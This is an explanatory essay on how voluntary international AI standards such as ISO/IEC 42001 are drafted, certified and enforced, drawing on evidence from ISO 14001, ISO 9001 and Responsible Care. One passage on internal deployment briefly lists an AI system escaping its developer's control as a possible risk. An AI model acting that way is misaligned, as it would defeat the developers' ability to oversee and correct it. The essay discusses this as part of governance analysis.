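# Can Slow, Voluntary International Standards Influence AI Development?

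## What are international AI standards, and how are they made?

International AI standards are published documents that set out common terms, requirements or test methods for AI systems or the organisations that build and use them. Committees of experts write them, usually over 18 to 36 months, and no company has to follow them. Some AI governance researchers still urge specialists to join those committees, because laws, contracts and courts can later give the documents force. Others consider the effort wasted, arguing that the standards are unenforceable, favour the industry and arrive after the technology has changed.

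### What counts as a standard

The usual definition of a standard comes from ISO/IEC Guide 2, a vocabulary that two of the main standards bodies maintain for their own work. It defines a standard as a document, agreed by consensus and approved by a recognised body, that gives rules, guidelines or characteristics for some activity or its results and is meant for repeated use. Roberts and Ziosi use this definition in *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*, a study based on interviews with 50 AI standards experts. They set aside a wider definition from the political scientists Tim Büthe and Walter Mattli, which includes rules from business consortia and open-source communities, because it covers too many kinds of document to analyse together. The narrow definition is also useful in practice because governments and trade agreements give particular weight to documents from recognised bodies.

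A law differs from a standard because a legislature enacts it and the state can punish whoever breaks it. A treaty binds the governments that ratify it. A company can set its own policy without anyone else's agreement. For example, an AI developer can publish a safety framework that states which dangerous capabilities trigger which safeguards, then rewrite it whenever it likes. The International Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, notes in *AI governance and standards* (2025) that statements of principle are easier to confuse with standards. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, adopted its AI Principles in 2019, and the G7 governments adopted a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI in 2023. Governments agreed on both outside the drafting and voting procedure of any standards body.

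### The organisations and the committee

The two most important bodies for international AI standards are non-governmental organisations in Geneva. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) handles electrical and electronic technology, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) covers most other sectors, and the two work together on information technology, according to the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA). The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) is a United Nations agency whose AI standards mostly concern the use of AI inside communication networks. The World Trade Organization formally recognises all three. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) is a professional association that publishes its own standards, including IEEE 7003-2024 on dealing with bias in algorithms.

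The European counterparts to ISO and IEC are CEN, the European Committee for Standardization, and CENELEC, which covers electrical technology. In May 2023, the European Commission asked them to write standards supporting the EU's AI Act. They can also adopt international documents. DIN's *Information technology* (2025), a project page from the German standards body, lists September 2025 as the start date for the European adoption of one ISO/IEC document.

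ISO and IEC do their AI work through a joint committee, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, or SC 42 for short. JTC 1 is its parent committee for information technology. According to ISO, SC 42 was created in 2017. It first met in Beijing in April 2018. The American National Standards Institute (ANSI) runs its secretariat.

The members of SC 42 are national standards bodies, one for each country. *JTC 1/SC 42 Business Plan 2022* (ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, 2022) lists ANSI for the United States, BSI for the United Kingdom, DIN for Germany and SAC for China. Each member has one vote, so Malta, which is also on the list, has as much voting power as China. Companies have no vote, but national bodies can send company employees as experts. Countries may join as participating members, who must vote, or as observers, who follow the work and may comment. Outside organisations such as the OECD, the European Commission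 and IEEE have liaison status, which lets them read documents and contribute but not vote.

The committee has grown quickly. In December 2020 ISO listed 31 participating members and six published standards. ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *JTC 1/SC 42 Business Plan* (2024) lists 65 national members as of September 2024, 40 of them participating (45 elsewhere in the document), with 32 published standards, 44 active projects and more than 800 experts. In April 2026 the reseller iTeh Standards listed 45 published standards on its page *ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42*.

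That total overstates how many rules exist because it includes technical reports, which survey a subject and contain no requirements. By September 2022, these made up nine of the committee's fourteen publications. One report, an overview of ethical and societal concerns, explicitly states that it does not advocate any particular set of values. Other documents define terms such as "bias" so that later standards can use them without defining them again.

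### One standard from proposal to publication

SC 42's best-known standard is ISO/IEC 42001, which covers how an organisation should manage its AI. According to a committee history published by ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2024), the committee was considering such a standard before the project to write it began. It set up an advisory group on the subject at a meeting in Tokyo in October 2019 and approved a study justifying the standard in April 2020.

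*Proposed ISO Standard on Risk Management of AI*, by the law firm CMS, explains that ISO's procedure has six stages. The first is a vote on whether the standard is needed. The proposal for ISO/IEC 42001 circulated as NP 5394 and is reproduced in BSI's *ISO/IEC NP 5394 Information Technology*. The proposers wanted organisations to be able to show that they had working processes for problems such as biased training data, unsafe behaviour and decisions nobody could explain. They also expected governments to use certification against the standard as a basis for regulation. SC 42 finished approving the proposal on 26 August 2020, according to ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *SC 42 Business Plan 2021* (2021). It assigned the work to its group on foundational standards, with Marta Janczarski of Canada as editor, and approved a project plan that October.

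In the preparatory stage, the working group writes drafts until one is ready for the whole committee. This version is called the committee draft, and ISO/IEC 42001 had reached it by September 2021. National members then comment on the draft, and the working group revises it until the committee agrees to advance it to the next stage.

The next version, the draft international standard, goes to all national members of ISO and IEC, including those outside SC 42. The ballot lasts twelve weeks, according to ISO's entry for a current draft, and national bodies can use that time to ask for public comments. In Britain, BSI took comments on *BS ISO/IEC 42001. Information Technology. Artificial intelligence. Management system* (2022) from 14 November 2022, about two weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, to 10 January 2023. McGarr, writing from inside BSI to appeal for comments, put the number of countries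 involved at 50 in *How a standard in development (ISO/IEC 42001) can meet collective AI Governance*.

Both the draft and the final draft of a standard need approval from at least 75% of the voting member bodies, according to ISO (2025). The last ballot for ISO/IEC 42001 ran from 6 October to 1 December 2023, according to the cover of the final draft of ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Management system* (2023). ISO/IEC published the standard on 18 December 2023.

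ISO normally allows a project 18 to 36 months. That period starts when members approve the proposal, and a committee that misses a limit date must act or risk losing the project, according to an ISO planning chart. ISO/IEC 42001 was due on 26 August 2023, exactly three years after approval, according to the catalogue entry for ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2023). It came out nearly four months late. The whole effort took a little over four years, counting from the advisory group in Tokyo. How much such a delay matters depends on how fast the subject changes.

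ISO/IEC Guide 2 describes consensus, the word used in the definition, as general agreement without sustained opposition on substantial issues from any important part of the interests concerned, after an attempt to reconcile the arguments. This does not require unanimity. If 40 members cast votes, a draft can pass with 30 in favour and ten against. Members can also be outvoted on smaller matters. In October 2024, the committee extended the schedule for ISO/IEC 42102, a scheme for describing the methods and capabilities of AI systems, by nine months and moved its publication to April 2027, despite an objection by the United Kingdom (ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, 2024).

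### Standards for processes and standards for products

ISO/IEC 42001 is a process standard, which means it sets how an organisation must work. The 51-page text has the same clause structure as the older standards for managing quality (ISO 9001) and information security (ISO/IEC 27001), so a company can extend a management system it already runs to cover AI.

An organisation that wants to conform first decides which of its activities the management system covers. Its senior managers adopt an AI policy and assign responsibilities. The organisation then assesses the risks of its AI and decides how to treat them. It separately assesses how an AI system could affect individuals, groups and society. The remaining clauses cover staff competence, records, monitoring, internal audits, management reviews and correcting failures. One annex lists reference controls, and a second explains how to carry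 them out. According to *ISO standard offers AI Management System template*, by the privacy professionals' association IAPP, the controls cover subjects such as the computing, data and people that an AI system needs, its development and operation over time, and the handling of its data.

None of this specifies how accurate, robust or safe a model has to be. The drafters deliberately left the details of risk management and data quality to each organisation, which may draw on other standards and its own experience. Two developers could therefore both conform and release models with very different weaknesses.

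A product standard sets properties or tests for the product itself. Singapore has proposed one for generative AI, ISO/IEC 42119-8. *Singapore pushes faster global AI-standards framework* (Galvez, 2026) reported the proposal when SC 42 met in Singapore in April 2026. The standard would cover benchmarking, in which testers give a model a fixed set of tasks and score the answers, and red teaming, in which they try to provoke harmful or faulty behaviour. The purpose is to make results reproducible and comparable. At present, two laboratories can test the same language model in different ways and get results that can't be compared. A common method would help, but it would not settle what score is good enough, which a regulator or buyer might have to decide.

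### Certification and who pays for it

A company can say that it follows a standard, but customers may not believe it. Certification is a third party's statement, after an audit, that the organisation or product meets the standard. ISO does not inspect companies or award certificates. Private certification bodies do the audits, as CEPA points out.

An audit against ISO/IEC 42001 has two stages, according to *What Is ISO/IEC 42001?*, a page from Sensiba, a firm that sells such audits. In the first, the auditor reads the company's policies and procedures, checks whether it understands the requirements and reports any gaps. In the second, the auditor looks for evidence that the company works as its documents describe. The certificate covers only the activities that the company chose to include. The certificates held by large technology companies, including Google and Microsoft, cover parts of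 their AI operations.

Accreditation is a check on the auditors, in which an accreditation body, usually one for each country, assesses whether a certification body is competent to certify against a given standard. SC 42 wrote another standard for this purpose, ISO/IEC 42006, which was published in 2025. According to its ISO/IEC draft, the aim is to make certificates from different firms comparable. In January 2026, two years after ISO/IEC 42001 came out, the UK Accreditation Service accredited BSI as its first certification body for that standard. BSI also represents Britain in SC 42 and sells the British edition of the standard.

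The company under audit pays the certification body, and often pays consultants to help it prepare. The certification body pays for its own accreditation. CEPA expects large companies to absorb such costs easily and small vendors to struggle with them. Auditors have a conflict of interest because they depend on fees from the firms they judge, and accreditation exists partly to limit this problem. Reading a standard usually costs money too. For example, ISO charges 67 Swiss francs for the draft of ISO/IEC 42102.

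### What "voluntary" means

The requirements in a standard use the word "shall", but they apply only to an organisation that claims to conform. ISO and IEC cannot send inspectors, impose fines or order a developer to adopt ISO/IEC 42001. They own the copyright, so they can object if a firm copies the text without permission. The only penalty a certification body can impose is to refuse or withdraw a certificate.

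Standards are thus voluntary in the sense that the body that publishes them cannot enforce them, but others can give them force. A legislature can cite a standard in a statute, a customer can write it into a contract, and a court can treat it as evidence of what careful firms do. Roberts and Ziosi note that a World Trade Organization agreement also encourages governments to base technical regulations on international standards where these exist, with broad exceptions where a standard would be ineffective or unsuitable. National members voting on ISO/IEC 42001 were warned on the cover of the final draft that national regulations might one day refer to such a text, and that members might have to judge the draft with that in mind.

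## How could a document nobody must follow change what AI developers do?

In *Standards for AI Governance*, Cihon (2019) made an early, detailed case for using international standards to make advanced AI safer. He worried that governments competing to attract AI companies would relax their oversight, and that laboratories racing each other would neglect safety. Both problems cross borders. He pointed to ISO, IEC and IEEE, which already had long experience of getting experts to agree, rather than proposing a new international agency. Governments, customers and other institutions could then give the resulting standards force.

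O'Keefe, Leung and Anderljung renewed the call in a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, written while the EU's AI Act was still a proposal. They were concerned with transformative AI, meaning AI whose effects on society would rival those of the industrial revolution. They argued that US lawmakers often take mandatory safety measures from privately written standards, so people who want a measure in law have good reason to get it into a standard first. They described this claim as mainly empirical and did not think this approach was necessarily the best way to regulate a technology.

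### From expert advice to changed practice

The theory is that experts tell a committee what they know, the committee agrees on a text, somebody with power over developers adopts it, and developers then change how they work.

The expert advice is useful only if somebody knows what makes an AI system safer and that person takes part. In 2019 neither condition held very well. Cihon found that, of the leading AI organisations, only Google and Microsoft sat on the American committee that feeds into SC 42, and none sat on the British one. He thought AI researchers had the expertise and money to influence standards but lacked current information about the committees and experience of working in them. O'Keefe and colleagues were encouraged that companies, academics and civil society groups seemed willing to endorse some concrete safety measures. But they conceded that a method for reliably aligning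 an AI system with human values was still a goal of research, which means committees could not yet standardise one.

The useful content must also survive the negotiation. Cihon was fairly optimistic that it would, because the committees expect members to argue on technical grounds and small changes to a draft often settle a dispute. He added in a footnote that technical reasoning can support several versions of the same standard, each of which benefits different parties. O'Keefe and colleagues were more worried, because company employees make up a large share of the participants and could steer the text towards their employers' interests.

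Both expected the process to be slow but faster than the alternatives. In United Nations University's *AI & Global Governance*, a short public version of his argument, Cihon wrote that a standard normally takes no more than four years to publish. He compared this with the OECD's principles on data privacy, which had no real force for almost 40 years.

### Why some standards spread by themselves

Whether firms adopt a standard depends largely on who gains when they do. If a laptop maker ignores the Wi-Fi protocol, its laptops can't join customers' networks. Nobody has to enforce the protocol, because every firm gains by matching the others. Cihon calls such standards network standards. Firms may still fight over which version to choose, especially if one of them owns patents on it, but once they settle on one, they have little reason to abandon it.

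A factory that ignores a pollution standard saves money while its neighbours breathe the smoke. Economists call a cost that falls on outsiders a negative externality. Cihon calls standards that limit such costs "enforced standards" because they need a regulator, a customer or public pressure to enforce them.

In *International "Standards" and International Governance*, Abbott and Snidal distinguish two kinds of strategic situation. In a coordination problem, everyone does best by doing the same thing. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, each party gains by breaking the rule whatever the others do, although all would be better off if everybody kept it. Two AI developers could easily be in a Prisoner's Dilemma. Both might prefer that each spend two months testing a new model for dangerous abilities, but either could win customers by skipping the tests.

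Cihon combines this distinction with the one between product and process standards. His examples include the following.

| | Product standard | Process standard |
|---|---|---|
| Network standard | Wi-Fi connection protocols (IEEE 802.11) | Quality management that buyers and suppliers recognise across borders (ISO 9001) |
| Enforced standard | Paper from sustainable sources, with checks along the supply chain (Forest Stewardship Council) | Environmental management, with certification by a third party (ISO 14001) |

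Most AI safety measures belong in the bottom row. For example, a developer that tests whether its model would help somebody make a biological weapon pays for the tests and may have to delay a release. The benefit goes to the public, and a customer who wants help with spreadsheets gets almost none of it. But customers notice when a product is unreliable and can buy another one, so a developer has some commercial reason to follow a reliability standard even if nobody enforces it.

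Some standards fit more than one row of the table. Cihon places ISO/IEC 27001, the information security standard, in the network row because it helps firms adopt good practice and trade with each other. But when a company has weak security, much of the harm falls on the people whose data leak. ISO/IEC 42001 is mixed in the same way. A supplier gains from a certificate that its customers recognise, but the standard also requires it to assess effects on individuals and society, which mostly benefits people who are not its customers.

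Committees tend to produce more of the standards that spread on their own. In January 2019, Cihon sorted 17 AI projects at SC 42 and IEEE into the four groups. Twelve were network standards, including both SC 42 projects, which dealt with terminology and a framework for describing machine-learning systems. The five enforced standards included an IEEE project on making AI systems fail safely. The likely reason, which he gave in his United Nations University article, is that businesses give priority to the standards they need for buying and selling.

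### Who can supply the pressure

Enforced standards need outside help, and supporters of the theory count on several sources of it:

- Legislators and regulators can cite a standard in a binding rule.
- Trade agreements encourage governments that regulate a product to start from the international standard.
- Government departments can write conformity into their purchasing contracts, as the US Department of Defense does with some software standards.
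- Large companies can demand conformity from their suppliers.
- Multinational firms that must comply in one big market may find it cheaper to comply everywhere, and may then lobby other governments to bind their competitors too.
- Insurers can charge certified firms less or refuse to cover the others.
- Courts can consult a standard when they decide whether a company took reasonable care.
- Customers, regulators and job applicants may think better of a company that holds a certificate.

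Corporate purchasing already works roughly as the theory predicts. Microsoft's *Supplier Security & Privacy Assurance (SSPA) Program Guide* (2026) requires all suppliers of AI systems, including large language models, to provide independent assurance. Suppliers can submit a certificate for the international standard ISO/IEC 42001, but they can also meet the requirement without it by commissioning an assessment against Microsoft's own AI requirements. Microsoft's purchasing software checks a supplier's compliance status before a deal can go ahead.

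A standard can matter in court even if no statute mentions it. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) argues that voluntary AI standards already have potential legal weight under American negligence law. It cites a 1932 case about a tugboat that lacked a working radio receiver. Most tugboats lacked one, but the court still found the operator at fault, because a receiver cost little compared with the cargo that was lost without it. By the same reasoning, an AI developer can't excuse itself by showing that its competitors skipped a precaution too. A published standard would help the injured party show that experts considered the precaution reasonable and that the developer could have known about it.

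Judges seem unlikely to turn to an ISO document. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) expect American courts to rely instead on the AI Risk Management Framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). They base this on cybersecurity cases, where courts rarely refer to ISO/IEC 27001 and usually consult NIST's equivalent. NIST is a US government agency and its documents are free, while ISO charges for its own. Trout and colleagues also think a certificate will almost never decide a negligence case alone, since courts weigh the cost of a further precaution against the harm it would have prevented. The records a company produces for its audit may help its defence more than the certificate does.

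The best historical precedent comes from insurers. As Trout and colleagues recount, American property insurers founded Underwriters Laboratories in 1894 because electrical equipment was causing fires. It wrote standards and tested products against them. No law required manufacturers to comply, but electrical codes later required certification for some products. For example, in 1995 Underwriters Laboratories studied a device that cuts the current when it detects dangerous sparking. It issued a standard for the device in late 1996, and the US National Electrical Code required the device from 1999, about four years after the study.

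AI insurance is still far from this point, because insurers can't require a standard as a condition of cover they don't sell. Joerg Proeve, an adviser to insurers, reports in Insurance Thought Leadership's *Insurers Struggle to Price AI Liability Coverage* that most insurers have decided for now not to cover AI liability, and that premiums for dedicated policies are negligible.

ISO/IEC 42001 sets no score for a model to reach, so an underwriter would also learn rather little from it. Trout and colleagues observe that it never mentions hallucinations, the false statements that language models present as fact. The nearest control is for an organisation to define and document how it verifies its systems. Trout and two co-authors disclose that they work for a company that maintains a competing standard with performance thresholds.

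### When a certificate is worth faking

Even after a customer or regulator has adopted a standard, developers may change little besides their paperwork. Suppose that following a safety standard in full would cost an AI developer 4 units of money and bring it 1 unit of direct benefit, perhaps from fewer failures. The developer would lose 3 units by complying fully, so it would choose not to, even if the public would gain far more than 3.

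Suppose a certificate is worth 6 to the developer in extra sales. Honest compliance then brings 1 + 6 − 4 = 3, so complying is now better than doing nothing. But the developer could also choose hollow certification, where it writes the required policies, prepares its staff for the audit and otherwise carries on as before, at a cost of only 1. It gains 5 if nobody finds out, but loses the 6 in extra sales if somebody does.

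Let q be the probability that the developer is caught. Hollow certification then has an expected payoff of 6(1 − q) − 1, or 5 − 6q. Honest compliance has a payoff of 3, so it is the better choice only if q exceeds one third. If the chance of detection is 10%, faking has an expected payoff of 4.4 and the developer fakes, but at 50% that payoff falls to 2 and the developer does better to comply.

The value of the certificate also matters. If it were worth 12, a one-in-six chance of detection would be enough to deter faking. If it were worth only 2, honest compliance would lose the developer 1, while faking would still be profitable as long as q stayed below one half. A weak incentive would therefore attract only firms that meant to cheat. Auditors can also wrongly reject firms that deserve a certificate. If they do so with probability r, honest compliance earns the developer 3 − 6r and beats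 faking only when q exceeds r by more than one third.

Real companies are less calculating than this. Cihon, Kleinaltenkamp and colleagues note in *AI Certification* (2021) that a firm may carry out some parts of a standard properly and others only on paper, sometimes because its managers disagree about how much they matter. Their review of the management literature still supports the example's main lesson that audits must be accurate and failing them must be expensive. They recommend repeated assessments by independent assessors who gather their own evidence instead of relying on what the company gives them.

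This is hard in AI because much of what matters is invisible from outside. Cihon and colleagues use the term "Potemkin attributes" for features that outsiders cannot detect without inside information, such as how thoroughly a developer tested a model before release. Customers can't discover a false claim about testing just by using the product, so detection depends on what auditors are allowed to see and on employees who speak up.

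Cyber insurance shows how low the chance of detection can be. Insurers asked applicants whether they used multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password. According to Proeve's article for Insurance Thought Leadership, about half of those who ticked "yes" had not set it up properly, though this is his impression as a practitioner and not a measured rate. Insurers began to check the answers independently only after a wave of ransomware attacks in 2020 and 2021.

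Detecting noncompliance doesn't fix a standard that requires the wrong things. Cihon and colleagues treat this as a separate kind of failure, in which firms comply honestly but the standard still doesn't achieve what its designers wanted. An AI developer might document every step of its risk assessment and then release a dangerous model, because the standard didn't specify which risks were too high. More rigorous audits would only confirm that the documents were in order.

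### Benefits without enforcement

Some of the claimed benefits don't require anyone to impose a standard. The simplest is a shared vocabulary, which governments need for negotiating and laboratories need for comparing results. Cihon suggested an international standard for measuring what AI systems can do, which might later support an agreement between states. His model was environmental diplomacy, where the Vienna Convention on the ozone layer provided a general framework and the Montreal Protocol later added enforceable limits.

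Cihon also hoped that standards would help rival laboratories and states trust each other. Publishing the design of a powerful system can be dangerous because others can copy it. A public commitment to a known standard would reveal something about how a laboratory works without giving away its designs. This benefit depends on enforcement more than it seems to, because a rival learns little from a commitment that the laboratory could fake without much risk.

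Rival AI companies may also break antitrust law if they share safety information directly, so they need an intermediary, according to *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). O'Keefe and colleagues argue that standards bodies can fill that role because American law gives genuine standard-setting special antitrust protection.

The benefit O'Keefe and colleagues stress most is that a standard gives lawmakers a text to use when they want one. Lawmakers can't easily cite a practice that exists only as a habit inside three companies or a passage in a research paper. A standard states the practice precisely and provides evidence that groups with different interests can accept it. O'Keefe and colleagues feared that good safety practices would otherwise be left out of legislation because nobody would have written them up in time. The same text can also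 make the practice easier to adopt and give outsiders a minimum against which to judge developers.

Cihon also made a more speculative claim about culture, that researchers who repeat a safety procedure often enough may come to regard it as a normal part of the job. He imagined a checklist inside a software package, with questions about risks that a researcher would answer before she could start training a model. But with repetition, she might equally learn to click through the questions without considering the risks.

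### Work that no customer sees

Cihon acknowledged that his argument weakens the further an activity is from an ordinary sale, because there is less market pressure to follow a standard for it. He thought a safety standard for basic research was unlikely to emerge without a deliberate effort by the AI community. Trade rules would not help, since the relevant World Trade Organization agreement covers only products and the processes related to them. He found many safety standards for medical equipment, robots and nuclear plants, but none for basic research.

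He later made a related concession in a comment on the post by O'Keefe and colleagues. He wrote that standards have difficulty influencing "the vanguard" and are better at spreading good practice from the leading firms to everyone else. Another commenter argued that a developer of transformative AI would have to go beyond any standard to be safe. Standards might then distract or slow the most careful companies while the least careful ignored them. This objection is strongest against long procedural requirements that prevent little harm. It is weaker against a standard that a law applies to every developer, because the careless ones could no longer ignore it.

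These limits matter because some of the worst risks may arise before a model has any customers. Kierans and colleagues give the examples of someone stealing an unreleased system to help build weapons and of a system escaping its developer's control. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) predicts that companies will deploy their most advanced systems internally first. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) points out that if those systems help design their successors, decisions that no outsider can examine will shape what the public later receives. It also finds that current rules don't clearly separate exempt "research" from regulated "deployment", so a company may be able to keep a system it already uses internally outside those rules.

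In the invented example, the certificate is worth 6 because of buyers, and a system used only inside the company has none. Without that income, the company again loses 3 by complying honestly. The chance of detection probably falls too, since no customer uses the system and few outsiders know it exists. Purchasing requirements, which already work for ISO/IEC 42001, therefore do little to influence internal systems.

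Liability reaches further, because a court can examine how a company handled an unreleased model that harmed somebody. But it applies only after the harm, and a developer can lose no more than its assets and insurance. On this point, Kierans and colleagues compare AI with nuclear power, where an accident could cost more than the whole industry could pay.

A process standard could in principle cover internal work, because auditors can inspect an organisation as well as its products. But a company certified against ISO/IEC 42001 can leave its research division out of the audit. Cihon sketched a stricter system for high-risk projects, in which laboratories would certify that they followed a list of safe practices and outsiders might monitor their use of large amounts of computing hardware in real time. He acknowledged that such enforcement would be new. Customers who buy access to a finished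 model have little reason to demand it, so a government would probably have to require it.

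## Did voluntary standards change companies' conduct in other industries?

Some voluntary standards did change companies' conduct, although a certificate alone doesn't reliably show how a company behaves. The best evidence concerns ISO 14001, the 1996 international standard for environmental management. American plants certified under it seem to have broken clean air rules less often than they otherwise would have. Other researchers found no effect on pollution, or found one only at plants that applied the standard in their daily work.

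The comparison with AI is fairly close because ISO 14001 is a process standard, like ISO/IEC 42001. A plant that follows ISO 14001 reviews its environmental practices, makes a plan, assigns responsibilities and corrects problems, but the standard does not limit the plant's emissions.

### Firms that seek certification already differ from the rest

A certified firm may outperform its competitors because the standard improved it, or because well-run firms are more likely to seek certification. The second possibility, called selection bias, makes a simple comparison of certified and uncertified firms nearly useless for measuring the standard's effect.

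In *The economic value of accredited management systems certification*, Li, Moffat and Kneller (2026) linked British certification records to company accounts. The data covered more than 34,000 firms certified to ISO 9001, the quality management standard, and about 14,000 certified to ISO 14001. Certified firms had 48% more revenue than uncertified ones and 17% higher labour productivity, measured as revenue per employee. After they adjusted for the firms' age and legal form, the gaps shrank to about 12% and 8%.

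They then used difference-in-differences, a method that compares changes instead of levels. Suppose revenue rises by 10% at firms that obtain a certificate and by 8% over the same years at firms that never do. The estimated effect of certification is the difference, two percentage points. This assumes that both groups would have followed the same trend without certification.

In this test, first-time certification raised labour productivity by 0.6% and lowered revenue by about 3.5%, but neither change was statistically distinguishable from zero. The margin of error for productivity is roughly −6% to +8%, so a useful benefit remains possible. Most of the firms in the test were also late adopters of old standards. Li and colleagues cite earlier research on car-parts suppliers in which the first firms to certify gained financially and the late ones did not.

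The UK Accreditation Service, which published the study, had little reason to want this result. The study puts more emphasis on its finding that firms with established certificates maintained their revenue better through Brexit and the pandemic. But those firms had chosen certification before the shocks, and the qualities that led them to do so may also have helped them cope.

Revenue is an indirect measure of conduct anyway, since a factory can pollute less without earning more. Pollution records are more useful here.

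### Certified plants and clean air rules

*Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance* (Potoski and Prakash, 2005) examined 3,709 American facilities that the law classed as major sources of air pollution. Only 151 had an ISO 14001 certificate by December 2001. The study measured the share of months in 2000 and 2001 in which regulators listed each facility as out of compliance with clean air rules. Regulators normally sent a warning and took several further steps before listing a facility, so the measure captures fairly serious failures.

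To deal with selection bias, Potoski and Prakash first estimated how likely each facility was to join, given its size, past violations, inspections, emissions and surroundings. They then corrected for that likelihood when estimating the effect of joining. Certification reduced the time out of compliance by 7.7 percentage points, which they put at about 25 days a year. That is a large effect, since the average facility in the sample was out of compliance for about 42 days a year, but the estimate is imprecise, with a margin of error from about 4 days to about 52.

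Much of the estimated effect comes from correcting for which facilities chose to join. Potoski and Prakash report that certified facilities were out of compliance 11.4% of the time on average and uncertified ones 12.5%, a difference of only four days a year. Their model produces a larger effect because it estimates that the facilities that joined would otherwise have done worse than the rest. This is plausible, because facilities with middling records were the most likely to join, while those that always complied or never did were less likely to.

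The correction depends partly on the assumption that a plant's emissions affect its compliance only by making the plant more likely to seek a certificate. Potoski and Prakash defend this assumption by arguing that clean air rules mostly prescribed equipment and procedures, not amounts of pollution. Their result also held when they relaxed the assumption.

They suggest the standard might work in two ways. Some managers break rules because they don't know them, and a thorough review of the plant's operations can reveal the problem. Others break rules on purpose, and an outside auditor makes this riskier. Setting up the system and having it audited cost between $25,000 and more than $100,000 per facility, so certification was more than a formality for most plants. Ferrón Vílchez (2016) adds that ISO 14001 encourages firms to assess their energy and resource use, which could reduce their environmental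 impact even where no rule requires it.

A companion study, *Covenants with weak swords*, looked at pollution itself. Potoski and Prakash compared more than 3,000 facilities regulated under the same law and found that certified ones reduced their emissions more than the others did. The "weak swords" are the standard's weak monitoring and sanctions. The two studies support each other less strongly than independent studies would, because the same researchers examined the same kind of facility in the same country.

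### Plants that hold the certificate and ignore the standard

*Which types of environmental management systems are related to greater environmental improvements* (2020) lists three groups of researchers, including King, Lenox and Terlaak in 2005, who were less optimistic that environmental management systems lead to improvement.

Aravind and Christmann (2011) offered a possible explanation after studying how well facilities certified to ISO 14001 applied the standard. Certified facilities as a group had no better environmental performance than uncertified ones, and neither did those that applied the standard poorly. Facilities that applied it well did outperform uncertified ones.

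This is direct evidence of hollow certification, which was the best strategy in the earlier invented example when detection was unlikely. It doesn't prove that applying the standard thoroughly reduced pollution. Managers who take a standard seriously may have already taken pollution seriously, so selection bias can occur among certified plants too. But a customer who sees only the certificate can't tell which plants apply the standard thoroughly.

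### Responsible Care and other voluntary programmes

The best-known failure comes from the chemical industry. Its American trade association required members to join Responsible Care, an environmental management programme resembling ISO 14001, and threatened to expel companies that consistently fell short. According to Potoski and Prakash's summary, a 2000 study by King and Lenox found that the programme did not appear to reduce members' pollution. The study's title, *Industry Self-Regulation without Sanctions*, indicates that King and Lenox gave the threat of expulsion little weight.

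Government programmes had mixed results too. Potoski and Prakash cite research showing that participants in the US Environmental Protection Agency's 33/50 programme significantly reduced their releases of the chemicals it targeted. But electric utilities that promised the agency they would cut their carbon dioxide emissions did not reduce them more than utilities that made no promise.

Comparing ISO 14001 with Responsible Care can't show that ISO 14001 succeeded because of its outside auditors or that Responsible Care failed because it lacked sanctions, since the programmes also differed in their sponsors, members and goals. Potoski and Prakash acknowledge that they have no direct evidence of why ISO 14001 worked. Their explanation about audits is a conjecture supported by interviews with plant managers and regulators.

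### Quality management and business growth

Research on ISO 9001 mostly concerns business results. Levine and Toffel's *Quality Management and Job Quality* compared adopters of the standard with similar non-adopters in a sample of nearly 1,000 Californian companies, and found that adopters were much less likely to go out of business.

The surviving adopters also grew faster than the matched firms, according to the World Bank's *The Effects of Adopting International Standards on Firms' Performance*. Their employment rose by about 10 percentage points more, their total payroll by 17.7% more and their average annual wages by 7.5% more. The payroll effect increased from 14% in the early years to 36% nearly a decade after adoption.

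Matching accounts for differences that researchers can observe, but not for a manager's plans. A company might seek a certificate and hire more staff because it expects a big new contract. Even if the certificate caused the growth, it may have done so by attracting customers who insist on one. A company can grow this way without improving its work, so higher sales don't rule out hollow certification.

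*The Financial Impact of ISO 9000 Certification in the United States* (Corbett, Montes-Sancho and Kirsch, 2005) compared listed American manufacturers certified to an earlier version of the standard with matched firms that had no certificate. The certified firms' profits relative to assets and to sales improved, typically within two years of certification, and the gains lasted for up to five years.

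The World Bank's review covers 28 quantitative studies of various standards, most of which found benefits. All 12 that examined sales found a positive effect, as did 13 of the 16 that examined profits. None was a randomised trial, and the review warns that many positive results may partly reflect better firms choosing to adopt standards. Journals may also be less likely to publish studies that find no effect.

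Some of the reported effects are hard to believe. In one study from the review, Goedhuys and Mohnen found that management certificates raised labour productivity in African manufacturing by 75%, while Li and colleagues found an increase of 0.6% in Britain. A certificate may well be worth more in a country where buyers have few other ways to check a supplier, but this is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

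A few of the reviewed studies measured conduct more directly. Among small and medium-sized Vietnamese firms, ISO 9001 and ISO 14001 certification increased the share of employees with formal contracts by 25%. In Uganda, coffee growers who obtained combined Fairtrade and organic certification had lower yields because they had to change how they farmed. They also earned less, since the higher price did not make up for the lost yield.

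The smaller harvests in Uganda hurt the growers, but they are good evidence that a voluntary standard can change what people do, since growers would not accept a smaller harvest just to appear compliant. Organic rules forbid particular fertilisers and pesticides, which leaves less room for interpretation than an instruction to manage environmental risk.

### Information security and the number of certificates

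ISO/IEC 27001, the information security standard, is the closest to AI in subject, but the World Bank's review discusses no study of it. Its main intended benefit, fewer security breaches, is also difficult to measure. Companies can hide breaches or fail to notice them, and a firm with better monitoring may report more of them than a careless one. Counts of reported breaches could therefore make good security look harmful.

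Supporters of a standard often cite the number of certificates instead. The 2016 figures below come from ISO (2017). The figures for later years come from Global STD's *ISO Survey 2024* (2025), a certification company's summary of the ISO Survey.

| Valid certificates | 2016 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 9001 (quality) | 1,106,356 | 837,978 | 1,474,118 |
| ISO 14001 (environment) | 346,189 | 300,410 | 676,232 |
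| ISO/IEC 27001 (information security) | 33,290 | 47,291 | 96,709 |

On these figures, the number of ISO 9001 certificates fell by about a quarter in seven years and then rose by 76% in one. Companies are very unlikely to have changed their behaviour that abruptly. Kline explains in *ISO 9001 Certification Number* that ISO depends on certification bodies to report the numbers. The total therefore varies with which of them report.

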